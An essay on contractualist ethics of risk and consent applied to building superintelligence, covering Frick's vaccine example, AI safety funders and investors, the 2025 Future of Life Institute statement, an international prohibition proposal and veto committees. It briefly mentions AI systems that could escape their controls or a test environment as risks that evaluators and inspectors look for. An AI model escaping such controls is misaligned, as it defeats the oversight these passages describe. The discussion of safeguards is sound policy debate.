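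Risk is hard for contractualists to handle. If they judge flying by its actual outcomes, a person killed by a falling aeroplane has a much stronger complaint than a passenger who would have to take a train if flying were banned. That would seem to forbid flying. Scanlon answered that people can reasonably accept such activities if those responsible take enough care.

Johann Frick looks at each person's prospects in advance. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise no protection, so about 1,000 children would die. Frick still thinks people could justify the second vaccine to every child, because it gives each child better prospects and nobody knows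 in advance who will die.

Similar reasoning might justify developing superintelligence if it improved everyone's prospects. Improving the average would not be enough. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to people's lives but carried a 30 percent risk of immediately killing everyone. Someone with 40 years left would expect 0.7 × 60 = 42 years, a gain of 2. A child with 80 years left would expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 years, a loss of 10, and so would have grounds to object even if average life expectancy rose.

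If superintelligence added more years, the child's prospects might improve too. A company could also improve poor people's prospects by sharing its profits with them. But people disagree about the size of the risk and who would benefit, so someone who expects a 50 percent chance of death may reasonably reject a launch that the company considers safe. Frick's account does not by itself determine whose estimate to use.

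Critics worry that it could also justify terrible treatment of a few people chosen by lottery. Researchers might be able to develop a vaccine for a million children by killing 100 of them in experiments, and before the draw, every child could have better prospects with the experiments than without them. Frick replies that researchers must be able to justify each stage of the plan, and that once the lottery has chosen a child, that child can reasonably object to being killed.

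An AI company would likewise need to reconsider its case for a project after each new test. Even if everyone had reason to accept the project when it began, they might have reason to reject the next stage if an evaluator found that the system could escape its controls.

### Does a funder need the public's consent?

Most AI safety grants do not create the danger they aim to reduce. If a funding panel pays for audits, the risk from misaligned systems continues, but the panel did not create it. People exposed to that risk can criticise the panel for choosing badly without having a right to veto its grant. Giving each of them a veto would also stop grants that could protect them.

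Funding can also contribute to danger indirectly. A control technique might lead a company to use a system it would otherwise have kept switched off, and a better test might help engineers build more capable models. The panel should ask what a grant is likely to cause, not just whether its purpose is safety. It could set a stricter standard for projects that might increase the risk to outsiders, and use its usual rules to choose between harmless ones.

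An investor is closer to creating the risk. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn has described his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that investing can signal approval, but has said that the world does not seem obviously better if he had declined, because Anthropic's founders could have raised similar sums elsewhere.

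The argument that another investor would have put in the money anyway matters to someone who judges the investment by its consequences. It is a weaker answer to an objection based on consent, because people exposed to a danger have not agreed to it just because someone else would have funded it. Safety grants funded by the proceeds might compensate them, but they still would not have chosen the exchange.

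### Public buy-in and the 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that technology companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

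Public buy-in is a weaker condition than consent from everyone at risk. A government might meet it with a large majority in a referendum, while millions of people still objected. The statement would affect the decision most by changing the default. Companies can now develop superintelligence unless someone stops them, but under the proposal they would have to wait until scientists and the public supported it.

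Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64 percent agreement and 5 percent support for the status quo. According to a comment below plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the 64 percent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until someone had proved certain things about it, and the 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The poll is evidence that many people want conditions on development, but it does not measure how many would approve a particular system after hearing a good case for its safety.

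Critics can object that the statement leaves the hardest decisions open. It sets no threshold for strong buy-in and does not specify whether the public means one country's voters or the whole world. Scientists may also be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built something close to it. If so, the first condition could make a temporary prohibition permanent.

Supporters can reply that the statement is a call for a policy, not a draft law. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People who would disagree about the details can still sign a short text. But the details determine who can block development, so signatories may find they wanted different rules.

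Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a more specific way to carry out a prohibition. Under their international agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. Verification is central to the plan because the governments do not trust one another.

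Such an agreement would need consent from governments, which is easier to get than consent from billions of people. But the United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's population, and a government may not represent its own citizens' wishes. Critics may also fear the power of a body strong enough to enforce the ban. Supporters would answer that letting a few companies decide also concentrates power, with less protection for everyone else.

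The delay caused by a ban could also deprive someone with a fatal disease of a chance at a cure, without her consent. A supporter of the ban can reply that not providing a possible cure is different from exposing healthy people to a risk of death. That distinction is plausible, but someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject it.

### Veto committees

Tallinn's philanthropic priorities have included veto committees, liability laws, limits on the speed of AI development and a global off-switch. A veto committee could stop a dangerous step, such as a large training run. This could protect the public without asking everyone to vote, provided the members represented people outside the AI industry and companies had to obey the committee's decisions.

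The number of objections needed for a veto would matter greatly. Suppose a committee has 15 members, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly calling a safe project dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one member blocks it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54 percent

If the committee needed three objections to block the project, it would wrongly block it only about 4 percent of the time. It would still stop a dangerous project more than 99 percent of the time if each member had an even chance of recognising the danger. These figures are much less reassuring if all 15 members rely on the same misleading report from the company, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

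A critic of Tallinn's list argued that veto committees would offer a false sense of security. He wrote that supposedly independent boards and government institutes had repeatedly failed to carry out their mandates because companies and others could influence, restructure, ignore or overrule them. He saw more value in citizens' assemblies with a broad mandate, because the public debate could give campaigners something to rally around even if a company ignored the assembly's decision. He also suggested helping residents oppose local data centres, which could draw on existing laws and organised groups.

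Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and passed the criticism to the people drafting the update. The objection applies most strongly to a committee that a company creates and can abolish. A committee with legal powers, its own budget and access to evidence would be harder to ignore, though governments could still appoint friendly members or change the law.

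Outside inspections could provide some of that evidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI laboratories. Before a system is released, inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks or ways for the system to escape from a test environment. A laboratory would have reason to welcome scrutiny of its rivals, but might worry about revealing its own secrets to them.

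Funders can support these ideas without applying them to their own grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that funders' priorities guide its assessors, who remain free to support other work. Its 2026 main round totalled $63.64 million, including $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Nobody had to show that the public consented to those grants, and critics of the campaign could not veto them.
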